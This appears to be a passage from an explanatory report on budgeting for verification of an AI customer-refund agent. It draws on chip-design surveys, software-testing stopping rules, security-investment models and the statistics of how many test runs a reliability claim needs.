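A change in the survey's method probably explains only part of this decline, at most. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the company stopped recruiting respondents from industry mailing lists in 2024 and began using a commercial provider that screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA warns against directly comparing results from before and after the change. However, only the fall from 24% to 14% spans the change. The fall from 32% to 24% came before it, and the fall from 14% to 5% came after it.

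Foster does not attribute the decline to a single cause. He says new chips contain more processors and depend more on software, so parts that work individually can fail when combined. Besides faulty logic, problems with power, timing and security can also lead to respins. Inexperience may also contribute. Siemens found the decline especially large among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. A newcomer could spend half its project on verification and still miss faults that an established chip firm would know to look for.

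Something similar could happen to the refund firm. If it kept verification at 40% of its budget when the agent took on exchanges, warranties and store credit as well as refunds, the number of ways the agent could fail might grow faster than the number of tests.

### Whether projects that verify more fail less

An industry-wide trend can't show whether one project would have done better by verifying more. It would help to compare individual projects' verification shares with their failures. No published analysis of these surveys appears to do so, though Foster has made several related comparisons.

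In Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) to the 2014 survey, Foster compared projects by size. Of the smallest designs, 27% succeeded first time, against 34% of the largest, even though one would expect larger designs to contain more faults. The difference is too big to be due to chance. Teams working on small designs had fewer verification engineers per designer and made less use of standard techniques, such as measuring which parts of a design the tests have exercised. Foster suggests that this might explain some of the gap. He later mentioned another possible reason, that more of the small designs contain analogue circuits.

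He then compared techniques directly and found that, in the 2016 survey, chip projects that used more verification techniques were more likely to succeed first time (Siemens' *Conclusion*, 2017). For the next two surveys he looked at FPGAs, which resemble AI agents more closely because engineers can reprogram them after manufacture. For these chips, the survey records escaped failures, which are serious faults that reached production. Projects without such a fault had used more techniques than projects with one, according to Siemens' *Conclusion* to the 2018 survey and its *Conclusion* to the 2020 survey.

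These results favour careful verification, but they don't show that spending a larger share on verification works. The survey counted the techniques each team said it used, and Foster cautions that it can't measure how well the team used them. Projects following safety standards for aircraft, cars or medical devices, which require a strict development process, didn't clearly have fewer escaped faults, perhaps because their safety features make the chips harder to verify.

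Even a project-by-project comparison of shares and failures would be hard to interpret, because the amount of new work affects both. Foster notes that projects with a very low verification share generally assemble already-verified blocks, while those with a very high share often design many new ones. New blocks contain more faults. In a survey, projects with a higher share could therefore have more escaped failures, even if verification prevented most of the failures they would otherwise have had.

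The same could happen with agents. Suppose one team builds a refund agent from a payment tool that the firm has used safely for years. It spends $100,000 on building and $25,000 on verification, and two bad refunds a month reach customers. A second team writes its own payment tool. It spends $100,000 on building and $100,000 on verification, and five bad refunds a month reach customers. The second team spent 50% of its budget on verification, compared with the first team's 20%, but has more than twice as many failures. If it had spent only $25,000 on verification, it might have had twenty bad refunds a month.

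Faults can also raise verification's share directly. In 2018, verification engineers spent 44% of their time on debugging, more than on any other activity. A badly designed chip takes longer to debug, which increases the time recorded as verification, and a manager who saw only the share might mistake the increase for thoroughness.

A company's wealth can push the correlation the other way, as it may have in Galileo's survey, because richer companies can pay for better designers as well as more verification. Separating these effects would require comparing similar projects that spent different amounts for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, such as a budget cut that affected only some teams.

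### Using a ratio as a check

To compare itself with chip designers, a firm has to count the same things they do. The chip surveys cover work up to production, so the refund firm should leave out its clerks and monitoring. Its verification spending is then $131,000 (the test copy, the tasks, the runs and the engineers who read failures) out of a total of $331,000, or 40%. The comparison is still loose, because the refund firm's figure is a share of money and the chip figure is a share of time.

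The firm should not worry if the figure is somewhat below half. It can correct a faulty prompt in an afternoon, and a clerk stops most bad refunds before the money leaves, so it has less need than a chip designer to find every fault in advance. If the figure were 5%, the firm should be able to explain why. Perhaps it bought a tool the vendor had tested thoroughly, or the agent only drafts replies that staff rewrite. If it can't give such a reason, it should look at what it isn't testing, although it can't work out from the ratio how much more to spend.

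Tracking the firm's own ratio over time is more useful, provided the definitions stay the same. A fall from 40% to 20% in one quarter could mean that engineers skipped tests to meet a deadline, or that they reused old test tasks for a new feature. Asking the engineers would usually show which happened. Capgemini's percentage doesn't help here because it covers everything an IT department does, while the refund agent is a single project.

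None of these ratios would make a good target. A manager told to spend half the budget on verification could meet the target by reclassifying existing work, without running any more tests. A target could also require a change in verification spending when the agent's error rate hasn't changed. If better coding tools cut the cost of building the agent from $200,000 to $100,000, the refund firm's verification share under the broad sorting would rise from 50% to 67%. To return to 50%, the firm would have to cut $103,000 from verification, although the agent would be making as many mistakes as before.

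## Deciding when more testing is no longer worth its cost

Economics has a rule for this decision that doesn't depend on what other firms spend. An organisation should keep testing until the next unit of testing would cost more than the expected loss it would prevent. A unit can be a day of testing, a batch of new tasks or a single check. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

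Suppose the refund firm can test for another week at a cost of $5,000. Its engineers think the week has a 30% chance of revealing a fault that would cost $40,000 after release and almost nothing to repair now. The week would prevent an expected loss of $12,000, which is more than it costs, so the firm should keep testing. Once the engineers have repaired the faults that were easiest to find, the chance may drop to 10%. Another week would then prevent an expected loss of only $4,000, which is less than it costs, so the firm should release the agent.

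A firm deciding whether to test for another week should compare the cost of that week with the losses it would prevent. The first ten weeks may have prevented an average of $20,000 of losses a week, while an eleventh would prevent almost nothing. The cost of a week also includes whatever the firm loses by waiting. If testing costs $5,000 a week and the agent would save $3,000 a week in wages, another week of testing costs $8,000. Testing also prevents a loss only if somebody acts on the result. If the firm won't move the release date and its engineers have no time for repairs, another week of tests is worth nothing for that release, however many faults it reveals.

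The rule also works for a single action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies it to agents that rely on stored information. The agent can act, decline to act or run another check, and the best choice has the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the check. At the refund firm, a clerk's three-minute review costs $1. If the clerk catches every invalid claim, reviewing a $90 refund pays for itself when the claim has more than about a 1.1% chance of being invalid ($1 divided by $90).

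### A formula for the release date

Okumoto and Goel (1980) turned the rule into a formula for conventional software. They assumed that a program starts with *a* faults and that testing finds the remaining ones at a constant rate *b* per day. If *b* is 0.05, testing finds about 5% of the remaining faults each day, so the number found falls over time. After *T* days, the expected number of faults left is *a*e^(−*bT*).

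A fault costs c₁ to repair before release and c₂ after it, and testing costs c₃ a day. If customers eventually run into every remaining fault, the total cost is:

C(*T*) = c₁*a*(1 − e^(−*bT*)) + c₂*a*e^(−*bT*) + c₃*T*

One more day of testing costs c₃. It finds about *ab*e^(−*bT*) faults, and each of them saves the firm c₂ − c₁. The best release date is when the two are equal:

(c₂ − c₁)*ab*e^(−*bT*) = c₃

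Solving for *T* gives:

*T* = (1/*b*) ln[(c₂ − c₁)*ab*/c₃]

For example, a program might have 100 faults and a detection rate of 0.05 per day. A repair costs $1,000 before release and $10,000 after, and testing costs $5,000 a day. The expression in square brackets is $9,000 × 100 × 0.05 / $5,000 = 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, and dividing it by 0.05 gives 44 days. At that point, 100/9, or about 11, faults remain.

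| Days of testing | Faults left | Saving from one more day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $45,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 20 | 37 | $16,600 | $531,000 |
| 44 | 11 | $5,000 | $420,000 |
| 60 | 5 | $2,200 | $445,000 |
| 90 | 1 | $500 | $560,000 |

The firm releases the program knowing that it probably contains 11 faults. Finding one more would take about 1.8 days and cost $9,000, which is exactly what it would save. The table also shows that testing for 60 days instead of 44 raises the total cost by only 6%, so the firm doesn't need to get the date exactly right.

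The number of faults left at the best release date is c₃/[*b*(c₂ − c₁)], which doesn't depend on how many there were at the start. A program with 200 faults would need 58 days of testing instead of 44, but the firm should still release it with about 11 left. The number does rise with the cost of delay. If each day of waiting also loses the firm $5,000 in savings, c₃ doubles to $10,000, and the firm should release the original program after 30 days instead of 44, with 22 faults left.

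These are the firm's own costs. Counting losses that fall on customers as well would raise c₂ and lengthen the testing.

### Stopping when nobody knows how many faults there are

The formula requires the number of faults at the start, which a real firm doesn't know. Dalal and Mallows (1988) solved this by using the number of faults found so far. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note that shares the title of their paper, explains the simplest version. Let *f* be the daily cost of testing and delay, *c* the extra cost of repairing a fault after release, and μ the rate at which testing finds each fault. The firm should stop on the first day *t* when the number of faults found, *k*, is no higher than a threshold:

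*k* ≤ (*f*/*c*)(e^(μ*t*) − 1)/μ

The threshold rises faster and faster, while the number of faults found levels off as fewer remain. The threshold therefore eventually overtakes the number found. With the costs from the earlier example, a firm that has found 89 faults should stop on day 44, as before. If it has found only 40 by day 31, it should stop then, because the program evidently had fewer faults than expected. If it has found 150, it should continue until day 54. In each case, about 11 faults probably remain.

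The note tests the rule on a simulated program with 1,250 faults. In the simulation, finding a fault before release saves a fifth of what a day of testing costs. Under the rule, testing stops after 82 days, with 989 faults found. The estimate of remaining faults at that point is 261, which matches the true number. If finding a fault before release saved the full cost of a day of testing, testing would continue for about twice as long and leave about 52 faults.

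The simulation follows the rule's own assumptions, so this accuracy is little evidence of how the rule would perform on real projects. According to the note, fixing one fault often creates others, which the simple model doesn't account for. The 1988 rule also requires the firm to know the pattern in which testing finds faults, and Dalal and Mallows (1990) extended it to cases where the firm doesn't. In *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, Dalal and McIntosh (1994) dealt with another common assumption, that the code stays the same during testing, which they called usually unwarranted.

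### How much more a late repair costs

Both methods depend heavily on how much more a fault costs after release than before it. The table below changes only c₂ in the earlier example.

| Cost of a fault after release | Best length of testing | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0 days | 100 |
| $5,000 | 28 days | 25 |
| $10,000 | 44 days | 11 |
| $100,000 | 92 days | 1 |

Many software engineers believe that the last row is typical, with a late repair costing about 100 times as much as an early one. A popular textbook by Roger Pressman puts the cost of a repair at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. In *Rubric*, Bossavit looked for the origin of these figures. Pressman cites 1981 course notes by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", and Bossavit found little evidence that an institute of that name had existed.

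Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every citation of the claim led back to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm or his related work. Boehm had real data from large 1970s systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, but other researchers can no longer examine it. His figures for small projects showed a much smaller increase. Menzies and colleagues also checked a later paper that listed nine "studies" supporting the claim, and found that only Boehm's book used real project data.

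The researchers then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded when each fault entered the program, when they removed it and how long the work took. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it removed.

| Type of fault | Median time when removed early | Median time when removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
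| Coding fault | 10 minutes, in code review | 13 minutes |
| Design fault | 11 minutes, in design review | 13 minutes |
| Requirements fault | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes |

None of these differences passed the researchers' tests for a real and sizeable effect. Only planning faults showed such an effect, taking 8 minutes to fix in an early review and 24 minutes in unit testing, where developers test small pieces of code separately. The slowest repairs didn't show a hundredfold increase either. For requirements faults, the time within which 90% of repairs were finished rose from 42 minutes to 126.

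This is good evidence against a universal hundredfold increase, but it doesn't show that faults found late are cheap to fix. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent early reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the organisation that had developed and promoted it. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less, so they may be weak evidence about huge systems. The researchers also didn't separate serious faults from trivial ones.

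The data stop before delivery, but c₂ is the cost of a fault after delivery, and this is the most important limitation for a release decision. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported large increases even before delivery, and theirs found none. That weakens the old claim about repair work, but most of the cost of a fault after release may come from something other than repair.

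Suppose correcting a faulty refund prompt takes an engineer a day and costs $1,000, whether before or after release. If the agent is released with the fault and wrongly pays $90 to each of 100 customers before anyone notices, the firm also loses $9,000, bringing the total cost to $10,000. A firm that would notice after ten wrong payments would lose only $900 on them, for a total of $1,900. If the other figures in the example stay the same, that firm should release at once and rely on monitoring.

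A firm should therefore estimate c₂ as the cost of the repair plus the harm a fault would do before somebody stops it. A textbook ratio doesn't account for how quickly the firm notices its failures.

### The 37% ceiling on security spending

Some spending lowers the chance of one large loss rather than removing faults one by one. For example, a criminal might find a way to trick the refund firm's agent into paying thousands of false claims. Gordon and Loeb (2002) studied how much to spend against such a threat and found that, under certain assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss.

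In their model, an attack succeeds with probability *v* and costs *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars on security lowers the probability to S(*z*, *v*). The net benefit is:

[*v* − S(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. Suppose every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Spending *z* then reduces the expected loss from *vL* to *vL*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the spending works, and the best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of *vL*, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* is *kvL*. The ceiling is the highest value of this share, 1/e or about 37%, which occurs when *x* equals e (about 2.72).

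The table applies this to an expected loss of $100,000.

| Cost of halving the remaining risk | Best spending | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $28,000 | $14,000 |
| $25,500 | $37,000 | $37,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $87,000 |
| $70,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

A firm spends most when protection works moderately well. If protection works very well, a small amount removes most of the risk, and if it works badly, even a small amount is a waste. For a similar reason, the most vulnerable system shouldn't always get the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later account of the model, gives an example of a firm that spends in steps of $1 million to protect databases that would each cost $100 million to lose. It spends $4 million on a database with a 20% chance of a breach but only $3 million on one with an 80% chance, because the example assumes that spending reduces risk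 faster where the risk is greater.

The 37% is a maximum, not a target. Because it is a share of the expected loss, a firm can't compare it with the half of project time that chip designers spend on verification. The maximum holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

Human review can fail to meet this condition. Suppose unreviewed refunds would lose the firm $60,000 a year, and clerks who catch every bad refund could review all of them for $52,000. If the clerks review refunds in random order, each dollar spent prevents about $1.15 of losses, from the first refund to the last. The firm should therefore review every refund, at a cost of 87% of its expected loss.

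In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed counterexamples in which a firm can remove a threat completely at a finite price. The best amount to spend could be arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, and arbitrarily close to 100% after Willemson dropped a technical condition on how smoothly the risk falls with spending. He also saw no reason to think that Gordon and Loeb's formulas for falling risk described any real threat.

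Hausken had already found a different kind of exception to the ceiling, in cases where the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. Agent testing often works like this. The refund firm's $20,000 test copy of its systems prevents no losses until somebody writes tasks to run in it, so a manager who looked only at the next dollar would never buy it. The firm has to first compare the combined cost of the copy, the first tasks and the runs with the losses they would prevent together, and then apply the marginal rule.

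### Why no universal split exists

Dividing a firm's money between building and verifying is related to a problem that Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) examine in *NOVA*. They study AI systems that search for new knowledge, such as mathematical proofs, by generating many candidates, checking them and training on the ones that pass. They remark that there is no universal split between generating and verifying unless one knows how well the system can rank its candidates before checking them.

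Suppose a candidate costs $1 to generate and $9 to check, and one in ten is valid. A budget of $1,000 pays for generating and checking 100 candidates, which yields 10 valid ones. The system could instead generate 550 and check only the 50 that look most promising. If its ranking is no better than chance, this yields 5 valid candidates. If half of the top 50 are valid, it yields 25. The best split depends on the quality of the ranking, which varies between systems.

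Building an agent differs from generating candidates, so the remark doesn't prove anything about a firm's budget, but the firm has a similar problem. How much it should spend on tests depends on how well they find the failures that would cost it most, and it can learn that only from its own agent.

### What changes when the software is an agent

Okumoto and Goel's model assumes that testing gradually removes a fixed number of faults from a program, but an agent has no fixed set of faults. It might handle a late claim correctly in 97 runs out of 100, and an engineer who rewrites the prompt to fix the other three may cause errors in claims it used to handle well. New kinds of customer request can also reveal failures that no earlier test could have found.

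A firm can instead estimate how often testing still reveals something new with the Good–Turing estimate, which Avestimehr and colleagues use to measure the variety of an AI system's output. Suppose the refund firm tests its agent on 300 different customer requests and sorts the failures by kind. If six kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next request reveals a new kind is about 6/300, or 2%. If an undiscovered kind of failure would cost $2,000 on average, testing one more request prevents an expected loss of $40. That justifies spending $1.84 to run the agent on a request from the firm's records and a few minutes to read the result, but not paying an expert $400 to write a new task.

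The estimate works only if the test requests resemble the ones the agent will receive. Running the same 100 tasks three times doesn't count as 300 different requests. Avestimehr and colleagues also warn that a related formula, which forecasts how many new kinds more sampling would reveal, no longer applies directly once the system producing the samples changes.

Because prompts and models change often, test results soon go out of date. A firm that plans to switch models next month should therefore spend less on testing the current one and more on writing test tasks, which it can reuse on the new model.

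Another approach is to stop testing once the agent's success rate is known precisely enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK government's AI Security Institute that does this automatically. It keeps sampling where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or no longer becoming more precise. In nine trials, each with about 2,000 planned test attempts, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. Its scores differed from those of the full tests by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

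This removes a lot of waste, but a more precise estimate isn't always useful. Suppose the refund firm would release any agent that succeeds in at least 90% of runs. If it already knows that the true rate is between 94% and 98%, a more precise figure won't change its decision. If the range is 88% to 92%, further runs could prevent a bad release.

Pilditch also warns that a test can stop before a rare event appears. The program therefore samples more cautiously when the measured success rate falls below 1%, mainly so that testers don't miss a dangerous ability that a model shows only occasionally. An agent that succeeds in 99.5% of runs doesn't trigger this safeguard, although its rare failures may be what the firm most needs to find. The firm could trigger it by having the program count failures instead of successes.

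### Rare losses can outweigh common ones

The marginal rule is hardest to apply when most of the expected loss comes from events that testing almost never shows. Suppose the refund agent handles 52,000 refunds a year and makes a $50 mistake in 1% of them. These mistakes cost $26,000 a year. Each refund also carries a one-in-a-million chance that the agent starts a chain of false payments costing $1 million. The expected cost of that failure is $52,000 a year, twice the cost of the ordinary mistakes.

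A test of 300 runs has only a 0.03% chance of showing the larger failure. The firm would need about a million runs to see it once on average, which would cost $1.84 million in fees. The rule correctly rejects those runs, but the firm should still protect itself against the failure. An engineer could cap refunds in the payment system at $5,000 an hour with a day or two of work. The firm should therefore apply the rule separately to each kind of protection, and estimate the chance of a disaster from the agent's permissions and from failures elsewhere, not only from its own test results.

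Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and some losses would bankrupt the firm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* describes a safeguard that lets an agent act only if its expected loss is low and the probability of a loss above a certain size is below a fixed limit. A firm could apply the same two conditions to release decisions, so that it doesn't overlook a small chance of ruin when the expected loss is low.

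### Using the rule without a formula

A firm can apply the marginal rule by testing in batches and recording the failures found in each. Suppose the refund firm adds 20 tasks at a time. Writing them costs $8,000, running all 20 three times costs about $110, and a day of an engineer's time to read the results costs $600, so each batch costs about $8,700. After each batch, the team estimates what the new failures would have cost if they had reached customers.

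| Batch | Cost | Estimated loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First | $8,700 | $60,000 |
| Second | $8,700 | $25,000 |
| Third | $8,700 | $11,000 |
| Fourth (forecast) | $8,700 | $5,000 |

Each batch has prevented a little under half as much as the one before, so the fourth would probably prevent about $5,000 and isn't worth its cost. The estimates are rough, but the decision would change only if the forecast were too low by more than $3,700. The team should also check that the third batch wasn't easier than the others, for example because the same person wrote all its tasks in one afternoon.

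When the supplier replaces the model, the firm can rerun its original 100 tasks and the 60 new ones three times each for about $880 in fees. Even a small chance of finding a costly new failure would justify the expense.

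## Working out how many test runs a reliability claim needs

A firm may have to support a specific claim about its agent, for example that it mishandles fewer than 1% of refunds. The right figure depends on the stakes and on how much the agent does before a person checks its work. Once the firm has chosen a figure, it can easily calculate how many test runs it needs. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 independent runs with no failures.

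### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of succeeding in all of 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰). So if a firm sees 300 runs all succeed, either the agent's true failure rate is below 1% or the firm has been unusually lucky.

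To find the limit for any number of runs, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% describes the test rather than the agent, meaning that an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit will complete all *n* runs without a failure at most one time in twenty.

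The rule shows how little a small test suite can establish. AlphaEval, a benchmark Lu and colleagues built from the work of seven companies, has 94 tasks. Passing all of them would show only that an agent fails on fewer than about 3% of such tasks. The best agent they tested scored 64 out of 100.

Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good agents. The firm can allow a few failures if it adds more runs.

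| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
| 1 | 470 | 32% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 57% |

The firm has to choose a row before testing starts. If it repairs the agent after a failure, it has a new agent and must start counting again. It also can't keep repeating the test until the agent passes. If each test has 300 runs, an agent that fails 1% of the time has about an even chance of completing at least one of 14 tests without a failure.

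### What the runs cost

Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $1.84 a run in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard study, which gives a rough price for these claims. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* calculated a total cost of about $46,000 after the project had added more runs, which is consistent with the study's original $40,000. The table below uses $1.84 a run for model fees and assumes another $20 for an expert to score each run, which would pay for 12 minutes at $100 an hour.

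| Claim | Clean runs needed | Model fees | Expert scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in under 1% of runs | 300 | $552 | $6,000 | $6,552 |
| Fails in under 0.1% of runs | 3,000 | $5,520 | $60,000 | $65,520 |
| Fails in under 0.01% of runs | 30,000 | $55,200 | $600,000 | $655,200 |

Scoring accounts for 92% of each total. The refund firm may have to pay the total again whenever it changes the prompt or model, because the change can alter the failure rate. If it makes twenty such changes a year and wants to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1% after each, it would pay about $1.3 million annually.

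The $1.84 is an average over tests with very different costs. Testing one agent cost an average of $13 on the cheapest of the nine benchmarks and over $450 on the most expensive, in which agents operate websites. Kapoor and colleagues left one model out of the website benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Two other agents had accuracies within two percentage points of each other on that benchmark, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

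More recent customer service tests have been much cheaper to run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and hotel bookings. Each model attempted every task 20 times, making 10,140 runs. The paper estimates that these runs cost $800 with GPT-5.6-sol and $3,206 with Claude Opus 5, or about 8 and 32 cents a run, excluding the AI model that played the customer. At those prices, the model fees for 30,000 runs would fall from $55,200 to between $2,400 and $9,500, but expert scoring would still cost $600,000.

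### Cheaper scoring can weaken the claim

The firm can avoid most of the scoring cost if a program checks the results. Li and colleagues' program compares the shop's records after each run with the correct final records, but in 477 of the 507 tasks it doesn't check what the agent told the customer. An agent could therefore send the correct refund, tell the customer that the shop had refused it, and still pass.

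A less thorough program would miss many more failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool it used had also reported no error. A program that checked only for these signs of success would have passed two thirds of the failures.

If scoring catches only a share *s* of failures, *n* clean runs put the true failure rate below 3/(*ns*), not 3/*n*. If scoring catches one failure in three, 300 clean runs support a claim of under 3%, and the firm needs 900 to claim under 1%. The firm can estimate *s* from the sample of runs that experts also score, by counting the failures there that the program or model judge missed.

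Faulty scoring can also mark a correct agent wrong. *τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test in which agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong expected answers, in the other 24. If three tasks in a suite of 300 have wrong expected answers, a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time.

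### Whether the agent succeeds every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* introduced a measure for this, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. If nine of ten attempts succeed, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 84 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 70%.

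Programming benchmarks often use a measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits work in which a program can try several answers and keep one that passes its tests, but not refunds, because the first attempt may already have sent the money.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The first always fails the same 10 of 100 tasks, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second fails one run in ten on every task, so its pass^8 is 43% (0.9⁸). The firm could have a clerk handle the ten kinds of request that the first agent always fails. It can't do this for the second agent, because any request might fail.

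In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts at τ-bench's shop tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Newer models still vary widely in consistency. The table shows how many of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks each model completed in all, some or none of its 20 attempts.

| Model | Average success rate | All 20 | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
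| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had nearly twice as many tasks that it completed on every run. A firm that can recognise the requests GPT-6 Astra always fails and send them to a clerk might do better with GPT-6 Astra, despite its lower average.

Rabanser and colleagues found a similar problem across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, and every model often succeeded in one run and failed in another. Accuracy had improved much more than reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the customer service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

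Repeating a task can also reveal a weakness that isn't due to luck. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis. On one of its three types of task, 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of the tasks.

Many benchmark tasks are harder than an ordinary refund, so the refund agent may do much better. The firm can check this cheaply by starting with 30 runs. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 independent runs. If a run fails, the firm can repair the agent before paying for 300 runs.

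### When 300 runs count as 55

Repeated runs of one task are useful for measuring consistency, but they are weak evidence about other tasks. Statisticians describe how closely the runs in a group resemble one another with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if the runs in a group are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If *n* runs come in groups of *m*, they count as roughly this many independent runs:

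*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

A group of test runs can be repeated runs of one task or runs of similar tasks, such as ten late claims for broken vases. If 300 runs fall into groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, they are equivalent to 300/5.5, or about 55, independent runs. A clean record then puts the failure rate below about 5.5%, not the 1% that 300 independent runs would support.

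A correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task is not unusually high. Li and colleagues put the standard error of Claude Opus 5's success rate, a measure of its uncertainty, at 1.91 percentage points. About 610 independent runs would have given the same precision, only about 6% of the 10,140 actually run, which implies a correlation of about 0.8. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 850 independent runs and a correlation of 0.6.

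The refund firm runs each of its 100 tasks three times. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, those 300 runs count as 150 independent runs, so if none fail, the firm can claim a failure rate under 2%. Repeating the tasks more often would add little, because 100 tasks at this correlation can never count as more than 200 independent runs. To support a claim of under 1%, the firm could write another 100 tasks and run all 200 three times, again with no failures. The new tasks would cost $40,000 at $400 each, compared with about $1,100 in model fees for all 600 runs.

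The firm could save most of that $40,000 by testing the agent on past customer requests that its clerks have already decided. It would need to remove duplicates and check a sample of the clerks' decisions. The requests would probably also be more varied than 100 tasks written by one person.

The formula comes from calculating the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to a record with no failures. The firm also can't estimate the correlation from such a record, because it has no failures to compare, so it has to use earlier rounds in which the agent sometimes failed.

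### Lyft's polite riders

Even thousands of independent runs can be misleading if the test requests differ from real ones. At a conference in May 2026, Nick Ung of the taxi-app company Lyft described a support agent that his team had tested on riders simulated by an AI model. According to *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026), the agent succeeded in 90% of these tests but performed poorly after release. The simulated riders were polite and patient and gave detailed answers, while real riders were impatient and often replied in one or two words.

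The team trained a model on what real riders had written and gave it characters such as a "Refund Seeker" and an "AI Skeptic". The tests became harder, and the gap between test results and live results shrank. DeVries, whose consultancy builds agents for clients, gives no figure for the agent's success rate after release, so the size of the gap is unknown. Running the original test ten times as often would have measured more precisely how the agent handles polite riders, but it would not have narrowed the gap.

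Suppose the refund agent fails with 0.5% of patient customers and 10% of those who answer in one or two words. If one customer in five gives such short answers, the true failure rate is 2.4%. A test with only patient customers would show 0.5%, no matter how many runs the firm paid for.

Li and colleagues' simulated customers are cooperative by design. They never change their minds or misremember an order, so a firm with difficult customers should expect worse results than the benchmark's. Simulated customers can also invent facts. Two AI judges flagged 6% of the simulated replies they checked for unsupported or contradictory claims, but human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined.

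The best way to get an accurate failure rate is to draw test requests at random from the firm's own records. If an important kind of request is rare, such as a claim for more than $1,000, the firm should test extra examples of it and report the result separately. Adding them to the main sample without adjusting for their rarity would distort the overall failure rate.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that rewording a task's instructions made many models less accurate. Real requests would be worded in many different ways, so a firm that tests only its own wording of each task could miss this weakness.

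### Claims that no test can support

Safety engineers faced the same arithmetic long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that their work on the subject began with a requirement that some critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand running at once.

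In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish such low failure rates for software. They found that models that forecast reliability from the decline in failures as engineers repair faults also need too much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If the refund agent completed 300 test runs without failing, there would be roughly even odds of a failure in its next 300 refunds, which take about two days at 1,000 refunds a week.

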